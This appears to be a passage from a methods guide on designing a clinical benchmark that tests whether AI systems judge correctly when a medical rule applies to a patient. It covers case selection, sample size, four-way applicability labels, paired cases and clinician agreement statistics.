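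A contradiction in a patient's record can also be what a case tests. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a language model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed the drugs of patients in English primary care and proposed changes, and an expert clinician assessed its work. One patient was a 32-year-old woman whose record contained a pregnancy from five months earlier and a continuing prescription for the contraceptive pill. The model advised her to stop the pill immediately, but the clinician wanted somebody to check first whether she was still pregnant. Deleting either entry to make the record consistent would have removed the problem that made the case useful.

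The records in this study came from a database of 2,125,549 adults, and those with any entries had a median of 666. The records contained only codes, without doctors' notes, so they often lacked a patient's wishes or the reason for a drug. The model's average mark fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. Normand and colleagues also excluded 23 of the 300 selected patients because of poor data or insufficient information. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an applicability benchmark should keep some of these patients, because the correct answer for them is that the record lacks the necessary information.

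### Why the record is not the answer key

A doctor's recorded decisions may be unreliable as the right answers for a benchmark, although using them avoids paying an expert. Normand and colleagues tested whether such records were reliable before they recruited their clinician. In the structured medication reviews carried out by English general practices, a professional goes through all of a patient's drugs and may record a code for the outcome. If the codes were reliable, drug changes should be much more common after a review that found a problem. Drug changes followed within three months of 30.8% of the reviews whose codes indicated a problem and 30.2% of those whose codes indicated none. There was no clear difference over shorter or longer periods either.

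A prescription may stay the same because the patient refuses a change or the doctor is waiting for a specialist's advice, or it may change for a reason unconnected with the review. Coded data rarely include the reason, so researchers usually can't use the data to work out whether a rule applied.

Fixed safety rules do not provide an answer key either. Normand and colleagues used prescribing safety indicators, which detect hazardous combinations such as a beta-blocker in a patient with asthma. In 22 of 73 patients who met an indicator, the clinician judged that no action was needed. The clinician agreed with every alert about an anti-inflammatory painkiller in a patient with a peptic ulcer, but with only half of those about missing liver tests in patients on methotrexate.

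Recorded diagnoses have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues had a language model compare 242,729 diagnoses from emergency visits with the evidence available at admission. The model classified 32.7% as fully supported, 37.0% as partly supported and 30.4% as unsupported, often because the supporting evidence arrived later or came from another hospital. A benchmark that used the recorded diagnoses as its answer key would penalize a system for correctly declining to name an unsupported one.

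Benchmark builders can use events recorded after the snapshot to find interesting patients, such as those who stopped a new drug within weeks, but the label has to come from clinicians who judge the snapshot.

### Finding patients for whom the usual rule fails

A random sample of patients would contain few exceptions. Normand and colleagues searched 200,000 patients, and only about 0.14% met one of their eight validated safety indicators at any given moment. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would include one or two. Benchmark builders therefore have to look for exceptions. They also need to include similar patients whom the rule does fit, or a system could score well by rejecting every rule.

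The plan below covers five groups. The frailty, multiple-drug and end-of-life examples in the third column are patients from the English study. In each case, the clinician rejected the model's advice. The last column is a proposal.

| Group | Usual rule | Patient whom it does not fit | Similar patient whom it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | Restart missing heart drugs | A very frail woman of 80 who had stopped four of them nine months earlier | A fit woman of 60 who forgot to renew them |
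| Kidney disease | Start lisinopril for high blood pressure | A man with narrowed arteries to both kidneys | A man whose scan showed normal kidney arteries |
| Pregnancy | Treat Lyme disease with doxycycline | A woman who is pregnant now | A woman whose pregnancy ended two years ago |
| Several drugs | Stop one of two prescriptions for the same drug | A woman who needs two strengths of ramipril to make up her dose | A man who received the full dose from two clinics |
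| End of life | Add missing calcium and vitamin D | A woman of 90 receiving palliative care | A woman of 75 with the same bone disease and years to live |

Normand and colleagues chose their 300 patients in a similar way. One hundred had met a safety indicator. Another hundred had met none but were matched to the first group on age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with the practice, so that a long drug list would not reveal who had met an indicator. The remaining hundred had also met no indicator, but the AI system had flagged half of them as needing a change. Choosing patients by the system's answers helped the researchers study that system, but it would be unfair in a benchmark that compares several systems. Cases for such a benchmark should be selected by the patients' characteristics.

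When a test deliberately oversamples some groups, its raw score doesn't predict how often a system will err with ordinary patients. If a test has equal numbers of frail and other patients, and a system errs in 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the others, its raw error rate is 25%. At a practice where only one patient in ten is frail, the expected rate is 0.1 × 40% plus 0.9 × 10%, or 13%. This calculation requires the test's builders to record how common each group is in the population they sampled, and a practice with more frail patients has to redo it.

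The English study shows how large the correction can be. The clinician found a problem that needed action in 74.4% of the 277 patients left after exclusions. Normand and colleagues then reweighted the last hundred patients by how often the system flagged people in the wider population, and estimated that 41.5% of that population had such a problem. They also estimated that the system would miss no patient with a problem, but only 44 unflagged patients were checked, and finding no missed problems among them is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

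### How many cases the benchmark needs

The number of cases depends on how precise the result must be. Suppose the builders expect a system to err on 20% of items in one patient group, and want a 95% confidence interval of 5 percentage points on either side. For independent items, the standard formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate and d the margin. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.05, this gives about 246 items. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The clinician in the English study found no problem in 71 patients, and the system correctly left 59 of them alone, or 83.1%. With so few patients, the 95% interval runs from 72.7% to 90.1%.

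Items are rarely independent, because builders save effort by writing several about each patient. A system that misreads a patient's kidney function will probably get more than one of that patient's items wrong, so another item about the same patient adds less information than one about a new patient. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required number of items by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items per patient and ρ (rho) is the correlation between items about the same patient. With five items per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the benchmark needs about 541 items from 109 patients instead of 246 items from 246 patients.

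Many questions in a very large benchmark can test the same thing. EHRBench has 960,067 questions, but it produces up to 16 from each template, most of them rewordings of one question with more or fewer options. A model that answers one correctly will usually answer the others correctly, so the benchmark provides far less independent evidence than 960,067 unrelated questions would. A benchmark can also have too few questions in a specialty to report a separate error rate for it. OGCareBench has 284 questions in internal medicine but only 14 in paediatrics.

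The cost then depends on how much clinician time the study needs. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration warn in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that expert evaluation becomes especially expensive when a study needs both a large sample and several experts. If three clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of the 541 items, they need about 270 hours in total. Repeating this for five separate patient groups, with 541 items each, would take about 1,350 hours, or 34 working weeks of 40 hours.

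Ten minutes may be too little for the first item about a patient, since it leaves less than a second for each of 666 entries in the record. Later items about the same patient should go faster because the clinician already knows the record, which is the main reason to write several. Builders can also save time where groups overlap, because a frail woman with kidney disease and twelve prescriptions counts towards three of them. But the more the groups overlap, the harder it is to tell which characteristic caused an error. In the English study, age, number of drugs and number of long-term illnesses rose together so closely that none of them separately predicted the model's mark. To separate the effect of frailty from that of a long drug list, builders need to seek out some frail patients who take few drugs.

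## Labelling whether knowledge applies

A doctor who reads "start an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure" knows from training that the advice assumes the patient is not pregnant and has healthy arteries to the kidneys. A benchmark has to state these conditions, because two clinicians may assume different ones and a tester who disputes a label needs to see which fact decided it. The first step in labelling is therefore to break the recommendation into conditions that a clinician can check one at a time against the patient's record.

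### Breaking a recommendation into conditions

Published drug studies contain many conditions that limit when a drug works against a disease. *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (Luo, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of these conditions, which two graduate students marked in 667 research abstracts. It contains 2,290 phrases for 1,119 drug-disease pairs, or about two per pair. The conditions fall into six types: dose, age, genes, sex, other illnesses, and body type, which includes pregnancy. They were often spread over several sentences.

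Luo and colleagues give "Fourteen male patients" as an example of a condition. The phrase describes who took part in a study, which does not by itself limit the drug to men. If labellers treated every description of the participants as a condition, hardly any rule would apply to anyone. They should treat a description as a condition only when the guideline states it as a limit, or when there is a medical reason to expect a different result outside the group.

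Guidelines add conditions that abstracts seldom mention. A benchmark needs to check at least these eight:

| Condition | What the clinician checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Age, sex, pregnancy | Doctors start with ultrasound for suspected appendicitis in children, but with CT in adults |
| Stage of disease | How far the illness has advanced | Sorafenib suits liver cancer at an advanced stage that surgeons cannot remove |
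| Other illnesses | The full list of diagnoses | Bupropion, an antidepressant, raises the risk of seizures in patients with bulimia |
| Other drugs | Current prescriptions from every clinic | Rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, speeds up the breakdown of the protease inhibitors that some HIV patients take |
| Test method and threshold | Laboratory method, specimen, unit, cut-off | A cut-off set for one laboratory method can mislead when the result comes from another |
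| Country | Where the patient is treated | The usual American regimen for tuberculosis in pregnancy leaves out pyrazinamide, which the World Health Organization (WHO) includes |
| Date | Whether a newer version exists | The WHO once recommended protease inhibitors as the first HIV treatment for children under 3 and now prefers dolutegravir |
| Patient's goals | Recorded wishes and priorities | Calcium tablets do little for a woman of 90 receiving palliative care |

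The list is incomplete. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test built on simulated consultations, annotators also considered allergies, earlier tests and urgency when they wrote the reference answer for each case.

Benchmark builders could use language models to extract these conditions. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 841 guideline documents, recording the population, condition, recommended action, exceptions and evidence grade. It used only American sources because recommendations vary between countries. The models found 3,796 recommendations with a concrete action, but only 2,800 passed a further check as complete decision trees, in which every branch leads to an outcome. Another language model did the checking, so those 2,800 may still contain misread conditions.

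Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, had less success with a WHO handbook on childhood illness. Their software could not reliably capture conditions that the handbook expresses through colour-coded flowcharts, so a doctor with more than 15 years of practice entered the rules by hand. Manual entry is also the better choice for an applicability benchmark, which needs dozens of rules rather than thousands.

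Software can still check some conditions against the patient's record. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, computed severity scores for intensive-care patients directly from hospital measurements. They excluded guidelines that depend on clinical judgment, imaging or descriptions of symptoms. Even the numerical rules needed exceptions. For example, a patient with long-standing kidney failure has a poor kidney score without any new illness. There is no agreed list of the illnesses and treatments that should change a score. Software can therefore fill in ages, drugs and laboratory values, but a clinician has to confirm what they mean for the patient.

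### CondMedQA and its five criteria

CondMedQA, the benchmark that Parekh and colleagues built, consists of 100 questions in which a fact about the patient changes the right answer. A question has to meet five criteria:

1. It contains a specific fact about the patient, such as pregnancy.
2. A standard answer exists for patients without that fact.
3. The right answer for this patient differs from the standard one.
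4. The standard answer is correct in typical cases, and the new answer is correct because of the fact.
5. Removing the fact brings back the standard answer.

The fifth criterion is the most useful, because anybody can test it by deleting the fact and reading the question again.

A language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote each question from two Wikipedia articles, along with the answer, the standard answer and an explanation of the difference. Software removed duplicates, ambiguous questions, and questions that included no patient fact or whose two answers were identical. Members of the research team checked the rest against the five criteria and medical references. Three annotators with medical expertise reviewed a sample of 30 questions. They agreed less often on whether the answers were accurate than on whether the questions were conditional.

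Of the 100 questions, 57 depend on another illness or a failing organ, 23 on the choice of a scan, 16 on a stage of life such as pregnancy or childhood, and 4 on drug interactions or genes. Parekh and colleagues print one example of each type. The appendicitis and Lyme disease questions pass all five criteria. Deleting "in children" from the question about imaging for appendicitis changes the answer from ultrasound back to CT.

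The bupropion question fails. It asks which antidepressant is contraindicated (should not be given) in patients with bulimia. The answer is bupropion, and the standard answer is supposed to be sertraline. But without the mention of bulimia, the question asks which antidepressant is contraindicated in patients with depression, and sertraline is the answer to a different question, about which drug to give. The answer changes partly because the patient has bulimia and partly because the wording switches from a drug to give to a drug to avoid. If both versions asked which drug to give, the answer could be sertraline each time, and the question would fail the third criterion.

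The tuberculosis question has a similar fault. It asks which drug replaces rifampin for HIV patients on protease inhibitors. The correct answer is rifabutin, and the standard answer, which should apply when the condition is removed, is rifampin. But rifampin can't be the standard answer to a question that asks for its replacement. The wording also reveals that the usual drug is unsuitable, which is the judgment the question should test.

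A related question has the wrong answer in its key. It asks which drug in the standard tuberculosis regimen "should be replaced" for a patient on protease inhibitors. The correct answer is rifampin, but the key lists its replacement, rifabutin. The system that Parekh and colleagues tested answered rifampin, and they counted this as one of only two reasoning errors among its 18 answers marked wrong.

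These faults don't show how many of the other questions are flawed, but they suggest that every question should use the same wording, such as "What should this patient receive?", so that only the patient changes.

### When a condition is unknown

Parekh and colleagues also built the system that took this test. It searches a graph of linked medical facts in which each link also carries a list of conditions. A language model compares every condition with the question and returns true if the patient meets it, false if the question contradicts it, and null if the question contains nothing relevant. The system then decides whether it may use a link e:

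G(e) = ∏ 1[L(c) ≠ false], over every condition c of the link

Here L(c) is the verdict on condition c, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A single false condition makes the product 0, which closes the link. An unknown condition counts as 1, so it does not close the link.

One of the printed examples contradicts this formula. A five-year-old boy has pneumonia and no known allergies, so the verdict on "penicillin allergy" is false. By the formula, any link with that condition should close, as the links that require pregnancy do. Parekh and colleagues leave it open because the boy has no allergy. A penicillin allergy can be a reason both to withhold one drug and to choose another, so a labelling form should have separate fields for conditions that must be present for a rule to apply and conditions that prevent it from applying.

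Letting unknown conditions through makes sense for a search. A short question mentions few facts about the patient, and if every unmentioned condition closed a link, the system would find almost nothing. A later step can reject an unsuitable passage, but it can't recover one that the search never returned.

No later step corrects errors in an answer key. For example, the 62-year-old man's scan report reads "possible narrowing, dedicated scan advised". Whether his kidney arteries are narrowed is unknown, so the search rule would let lisinopril through. If clinicians labelled the same way, a system would be marked correct for prescribing a drug that might cause kidney failure. The dangerous errors listed in Med Evidence Bench, the Chinese benchmark of laboratory reports, include treating an untested value as a valid one.

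But if a missing scan always meant "cannot be told", nearly every patient would get that label, because few people with high blood pressure have ever had their kidney arteries scanned. That would make the benchmark useless, since doctors routinely start the drug without a scan and check kidney function afterwards. Builders should decide in advance, for each exclusion, how to treat a record that doesn't mention it. A workable rule is to treat the condition as absent unless something in the record suggests it or good practice requires a check before treatment. A missing kidney scan would then be acceptable in a patient with no warning signs, but a missing pregnancy test would not be if the drug can harm a fetus and the patient could be pregnant.

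A record can also contain evidence on both sides, as it did for a woman in the English study who had a recent pregnancy and a continuing prescription for the contraceptive pill. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* by using four verdicts: entailed, contradicted, both and unknown. If the verdict on an exclusion is "both", their software leaves the guideline unresolved. But a guideline can still match when the verdict on an exclusion is "unknown", so their system has the same weakness as an answer key.

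After this matching step, language models acting as medical specialists rate each matched guideline as applicable, partially applicable or not applicable to the case. The system keeps any guideline that at least one specialist accepts, and it kept about nine-tenths of them. Fan and colleagues warn that these ratings describe how the system filters guidelines, not clinical accuracy. A benchmark could use the same three categories, but it cannot use these ratings as its labels.

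### How Med Evidence Bench checks applicability

Med Evidence Bench has the most thorough check of whether medical knowledge fits a case. Zhao and colleagues do not accept a cited guideline as proof that its advice applies. For each marking criterion, they compare the case with the conditions attached to the evidence:

- the patient's age and group, symptoms, other illnesses, medical history and drugs
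- the treatment or test, including the specimen, laboratory method, unit, normal range and threshold
- the country or region, and the version of the document.

Software runs the first comparison, using a language model and a library of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks. It returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the evidence supports the criterion and fits the case. "Insufficient evidence" means the support is incomplete, and "applicability mismatch" means the evidence belongs to a different kind of patient or setting. Physicians review each finding, revise the case or the criterion, and resubmit it until it passes.

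Each medical claim links to the exact passage in a dated source. For the patient with fatty liver disease, a tester who doubts the criterion about the FIB-4 index can read the sentence it is based on. When a new edition of a guideline comes out, the builders can find every criterion that depends on the old one, although Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this across successive editions.

This check is meant to make sure that the marking key is right, so the physicians repair or remove any mismatch before publication. The finished benchmark therefore has no rules marked as unsuitable for its patients. An applicability benchmark should keep the mismatches, because they are the cases in which a system might misuse a sound rule.

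### The four-way label

The label used here combines parts of these schemes and takes its options between yes and no from two more studies. In Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, 20 chief physicians wrote reference rules for 40 difficult patients. They marked 139 of the 240 rules as acceptable and 101 as conditionally acceptable, and recorded when a rule would become unacceptable and what to do instead. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), cancer specialists could tick an abstain box when the documents up to a cut-off date did not clearly support an answer.

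| Label | When the clinician chooses it | Closest existing category |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | Every requirement holds and nothing rules the advice out | "Verified" in Med Evidence Bench |
| Applies with changes | The advice holds, but a drug, dose, test or date must differ | "Conditionally acceptable" in Wang and colleagues |
| Does not apply | A requirement fails, or something rules the advice out | "Applicability mismatch" in Med Evidence Bench |
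| Cannot be told from the record | A fact that would change the label is missing or contradictory | "Unknown" and "both" in Fan and colleagues |

Benchmark builders have to decide how broadly to state each rule before anyone labels it, because otherwise two clinicians who agree completely about the patient could choose different labels. For a patient on protease inhibitors, "Give rifampin" does not apply, but "Give the four standard tuberculosis drugs" applies with changes, because rifabutin can replace rifampin.

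Benchmark designers also have to define "applicable", because other benchmarks use the word differently. In TeleMedBench, which tests online consultations, Zhu and colleagues mark a part of the plan, such as referral, as not applicable when the patient needs nothing new there. An answer then loses no marks for leaving that part out, but it can still fail for adding a harmful recommendation. An applicability benchmark should score answers the same way. For example, a system that correctly rejects lisinopril but recommends losartan, which acts on the same hormone, still endangers the patient.

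The form should require evidence for every label. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a prescription is safe for a patient described in 20 fields, such as allergies, organ function and current drugs. For example, 400 mg of ibuprofen is safe for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has impaired kidneys or takes the blood thinner warfarin. The benchmark's training material links each risk to the field that causes it. To check the labels, five medical students first judged 507 cases without seeing the existing answers. The myeloma specialists likewise saw no model output while they worked, but attaching a supporting document was optional for them, and an applicability benchmark should require it.

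### One patient and five rules

The patient below is invented. She is 31, has HIV and takes a protease inhibitor. Doctors have just diagnosed her with tuberculosis. Her other diagnoses include depression, bulimia and high blood pressure. Her last period was nine weeks ago, and her record contains no pregnancy test. The source passages come from examples that Parekh and colleagues published, and the labels are a proposal.

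| Rule | Label | Deciding fact | Source passage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat tuberculosis with rifampin, isoniazid, pyrazinamide and ethambutol | Applies with changes: rifabutin replaces rifampin | Protease inhibitor among her current drugs | Rifampin "is contraindicated with HIV protease inhibitors" | High for the swap, moderate for the other drugs |
| Treat depression with bupropion | Does not apply | Bulimia among her diagnoses | Bupropion "is contraindicated in patients with bulimia nervosa" | High |
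| Treat depression with sertraline | Applies | Depression, with no stated exclusion | Sertraline is on a list of usual antidepressants | Low |
| Start lisinopril for high blood pressure | Cannot be told from the record | Nine weeks since her last period and no pregnancy test | Pregnancy and narrowed arteries to both kidneys rule lisinopril out | High |
| Continue HIV treatment | Applies | HIV, already under treatment | Treatment reduces transmission before, during and after delivery | High |

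Confidence here means how unlikely it is that another fact or passage would change the label. The clinician can be highly confident that the record does not settle the lisinopril question. It doesn't show whether she has narrowed kidney arteries or whether she is pregnant, but only the second gap matters. Nothing in her record suggests narrowed arteries, so the missing scan doesn't prevent a decision. Her late period does suggest pregnancy, and a cheap test would confirm it or rule it out.

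She should continue her HIV treatment whether or not she is pregnant, so the rule applies even though her pregnancy status is uncertain here too. Labellers should choose "cannot be told" only when the missing fact could change the decision.

The sertraline label has low confidence because the passage names the drug but omits its exclusions and any information about HIV drugs. A clinician would look for a better source before signing the label. All five passages also lack an issuing body, date and country. A finished benchmark would need to record these, as Med Evidence Bench does.

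### Direct labels and paired cases

These five are direct labels, which means each records the right judgment for one patient. If she were real, a test using them would keep all the clutter of her record. But a correct answer would not show why a system gave it. For example, a system that never recommends bupropion would get the second rule right.

Paired cases test this by changing one fact, here whether the woman has bulimia. A system that uses that fact should reject bupropion if she has bulimia and accept it as an option if she does not.

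Shen and colleagues tested their models on pairs generated from guidelines that the models had not seen in training. They made four altered versions of each of 100 cases, two in which the right action stays the same and two in which it changes.

| Model | Original case right | Both right, action should stay the same | Both right, action should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 47% | 35% |
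| MedGuideX-9B, trained on guideline rules and altered cases | 74% | 59% | 51% |

The better model handled about three-quarters of the original cases but only about half of the pairs in which the action should change. The pairs in which the action should stay the same matter too, because they catch a system that changes its advice whenever any detail changes. The cases are generated, so the percentages do not predict performance on real records.

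Khosravi and colleagues used a cruder version of the same idea and removed the patient's profile. Without extra training, models classified up to 84.1% of prescriptions correctly, but removing the profile hardly changed their accuracy, so they were evidently relying on something other than the patient's details. About half of the safe cases in MedGuardBench are near misses that look risky.

A benchmark can also keep the patient the same and change the reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a correct chain of reasoning with a corrupted one and asks a model to mark the faulty steps. One of its 14 error types, "contextual applicability", is a step rewritten to ignore the patient's circumstances. This tests whether a model notices a mistake in someone else's reasoning, which is a different skill from avoiding the mistake in its own. A corrupted chain can also contain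 several types of error, so the score does not isolate applicability.

### How a pair becomes implausible

Changing one fact in a medical record without contradicting the others is hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave each of six models 150 exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each question that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In the rest, the answer stayed the same, the change was too large, the model asserted the new answer without support, or the response was unreadable.

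In one successful attempt, doubling a man's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled his correct first dose of the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed attempt, a model changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, which was realistic but did not change the answer.

In a second experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, software added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to the start of each question, and gave the patient's age as 45 if the question's opening didn't state one. The added sentence could contradict the rest of the case, for example by describing a newborn as 45 years old.

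Real records contain many more places where this can go wrong. Giving the 62-year-old man normal kidney arteries takes more than deleting the scan report. A later letter may mention the narrowing, and his kidney tests may have worsened after an earlier course of an ACE inhibitor. If those entries stay, the altered record is medically inconsistent, and a system that notices may be marked wrong for being cautious.

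Language models can't be relied on to judge whether an altered patient record is believable. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), several models tried to tell 50 original records from 50 altered ones and were right 50% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The altered records may have been convincing, or the models may have been unable to recognize bad ones, so a clinician has to read both versions in full.

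Builders can keep both records genuine by matching two real patients, such as a pregnant woman and a similar woman who is not pregnant. But the records will differ in dozens of other details, any of which might explain a change in the system's answer. Edited pairs are therefore still worth making for the rules where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### When guidelines conflict

If the woman with tuberculosis is pregnant, her first label is harder to assign. The usual American regimen for pregnant women omits pyrazinamide because there is little evidence on its safety, while the WHO's regimen includes it. Two careful clinicians could read the same record and choose different labels because they follow different guidelines.

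*GUIDE* (2026), a study of computer-assisted guideline writing, helps to sort such conflicts by rating two recommendations as exactly consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. Partially consistent recommendations point in the same direction but differ in scope, for example in the patients they cover. Many apparent conflicts are probably of this kind, and the clinician can resolve them by checking which group the patient belongs to. Real contradictions, like the one over pyrazinamide, require a decision about whose guidance counts.

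Zhao and colleagues compare the populations, conditions and recommendations of the competing sources, and independent experts settle any remaining disagreements. This produces one answer, but leaves out that a doctor elsewhere would be right to do something different. A better design gives each guideline its own label and includes the country and clinic in the patient snapshot. A system that follows WHO guidance in an American clinic can then lose marks for misjudging the setting, but not for lacking knowledge of the drug.

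No guideline gave a clear answer for 74 of the 100 lung cancer cases that Wang and colleagues selected. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary patients, but it shows that a benchmark built around exceptions will include many cases in which the experts' judgment is the only standard.

### When the rule fits but the patient's goals do not

The 90-year-old woman in palliative care meets every written condition for calcium and vitamin D. She has the bone disease, isn't taking the supplements, and has no blood test results that rule them out. Recommending them would still be wrong for her, because the benefit would take years to appear.

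One of the lung cancer cases shows a harder version of this conflict. A 68-year-old patient probably had a recurrence after surgery, but had scarred lungs and needed continuous oxygen. Treatment might control the tumour, but it might also permanently damage the lungs. More tests could clarify the risks, but not how much breathlessness the patient would accept for a chance of controlling the tumour for longer.

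The clinician should choose the label for such patients with their goals in mind, and record separately whether the reason is medical or personal. For the 90-year-old, the label for calcium is "does not apply" because of her goals of care. Recording the reason lets a tester distinguish a system that overlooked a kidney scan from one that overlooked a patient's refusal. If the patient's wishes would change the decision but are not in the record, the label is "cannot be told from the record", and the right response is to ask about them. This will happen often with coded records like those in the English study.

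## Getting clinicians to agree, and recording when they do not

One imagined clinician gave all five labels for the 31-year-old woman with tuberculosis. Another, equally careful, might have chosen "cannot be told" for sertraline, because the source passage names the drug without its exclusions. If the benchmark kept only one clinician's labels, a system that reasoned like the other would lose a mark, and nobody using the benchmark could find out why. A benchmark therefore needs labels from several clinicians for each patient and rule, and a way to tell a mistake from a difference of opinion.

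### Who labels, and in what order

The procedure below is a proposal that combines steps from several studies.

1. The builders recruit clinicians who make the decision in their daily work. For blood-pressure drugs in family practice, that means family doctors, with a kidney specialist on call for disputes.
2. Everyone labels the same 20 or 30 practice cases, compares answers, and rewrites any instruction that people read differently. The practice cases stay out of the benchmark.
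3. Three clinicians label each patient and rule alone. They see the patient snapshot and the rule, but no AI output and none of one another's labels. Each records the fact and the passage that decided the label.
4. The builders lock these labels and calculate agreement before anyone discusses a case.
5. A clinician who labelled none of the cases reviews each split, without names attached, and records why it arose.
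6. The builders publish the original labels along with the final ones.

In their article on cancer care, Zhou and colleagues ask for at least two qualified clinicians who practise on shared examples, score cases independently, send disagreements to an adjudicator and report how often they agreed. Med Evidence Bench also usefully divided the work among its 14 clinicians. Two set the scope, seven wrote the marking criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. All of them declared any ties to the tested models and to the bodies that write guidelines, and anyone with a direct conflict on a criterion stayed out of the final ruling on it.

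Two clinicians can show that a case is disputed, and a third supplies a majority. If three clinicians label every item and split on one in five, two more can label only those items to check whether the split was a fluke. This adds only about 13% to the labelling time.

### Why the labels must come before any AI output

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. A clinician who has just read the system's suggestion to stop ramipril will look through the record for reasons to stop it, and may miss a problem that the system also missed.

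In the English primary-care study, one clinician reviewed 277 patients with the system's output on the screen. The clinician and the system agreed on whether the patient needed any change in 265 of them, or 95.7%. Normand and colleagues suspected that anchoring had raised this figure and tried to measure by how much. They ran the system ten times on each patient. When it had originally flagged a patient, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but when it had not, it left the patient unflagged only 62.9% of the time. They applied these rates to the 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem and the 71 in whom the clinician found none:

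(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

Normand and colleagues treat 87.8% as the most agreement the system could have achieved on its own, and the remaining 7.9 points as the minimum effect of anchoring.

The comparison can't prove that much, because a system can be right more often than two of its runs agree. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of being right about each patient, and its mistakes are random. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. A perfect clinician who never saw the system's output would agree with it 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a system whose runs agree 87.8% of the time could be right 93.5% of the time, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the observed agreement (92.6% to 97.5%).

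The calculation also applies the system's consistency rates to the clinician's verdicts. Applying these rates to the 218 patients the system itself had flagged and the 59 it had not gives 89.3%. Some or all of the gap could therefore have arisen without anchoring, so 7.9 points is not a minimum.

Anchoring is still likely, given the design. The clinician found no problem in any of the 59 patients for whom the system reported "no issue", an output that could easily discourage a search. But the clinician didn't simply accept what the system proposed, and rejected all the concerns it raised in 12 patients, found problems it had missed in 28 others where all its concerns were correct, and judged its output fully correct in only 46.9% of all patients.

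Reusing anchored labels to compare models biases the comparison toward the model whose output the clinician saw. Normand and colleagues turned the clinician's reviews into an answer key and used it to compare six configurations of four models. The configuration whose output the clinician had seen came first, scoring 0.459 against 0.239 for the medical model MedGemma. The top configuration may well be better, but the answer key was built around the problems it had flagged.

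Researchers could measure anchoring directly by showing clinicians the output for a randomly chosen half of the cases and comparing agreement in the two halves. Normand and colleagues used a simpler design because only clinicians with existing access could see the records, and less than a month of access remained. A benchmark will last for years, so its builders should collect blind labels first. They can then show the clinicians an AI answer and record every change of mind as a separate label, which also catches facts the clinicians missed.

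### Measuring agreement

Suppose two clinicians label 100 pairs of patient and rule, using only "applies" and "does not apply":

| | Clinician B: applies | Clinician B: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: applies** | 90 | 4 |
| **Clinician A: does not apply** | 4 | 2 |

Percentage agreement, written p_o, is the share of pairs on which they chose the same label:

p_o = (90 + 2) / 100 = 0.92

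This looks excellent, but two clinicians who said "applies" almost every time would agree often without reading the records. Chance-corrected agreement tries to remove that effect. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 have the same form, in which p_e is the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

They differ in how they estimate chance. Kappa assumes that each clinician guesses in proportion to how often he or she used each label. Both said "applies" 94 times and "does not apply" 6 times, so:

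p_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

AC1 uses the average share of "applies" labels, written π, which is 0.94 here:

p_e = 2 × π × (1 − π) = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

The same labels therefore score 0.29 with kappa and 0.91 with Gwet's formula. Statisticians call a low kappa beside high raw agreement the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases. Critics blame the way kappa estimates chance agreement, which here implies that two clinicians who were only guessing would agree 89% of the time. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls it unrealistic to assume that raters always guess, since both may say "applies" so often because they correctly see that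 the rule usually does. With two possible labels, Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at 50% at most.

AC1 has the opposite weakness for this purpose. At least one clinician saw an exception in ten pairs, and both saw it in only two. AC1 barely registers this because the 90 routine pairs dominate it. Specific agreement measures it directly by asking how often, when one clinician chose a label, the other chose it too:

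specific agreement on "does not apply" = (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 4 + 4) = 0.33

For "applies", the same formula gives 180 / 188, or 0.96. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that such measures exist because agreement on the common result otherwise hides how often raters agree on the rare one.

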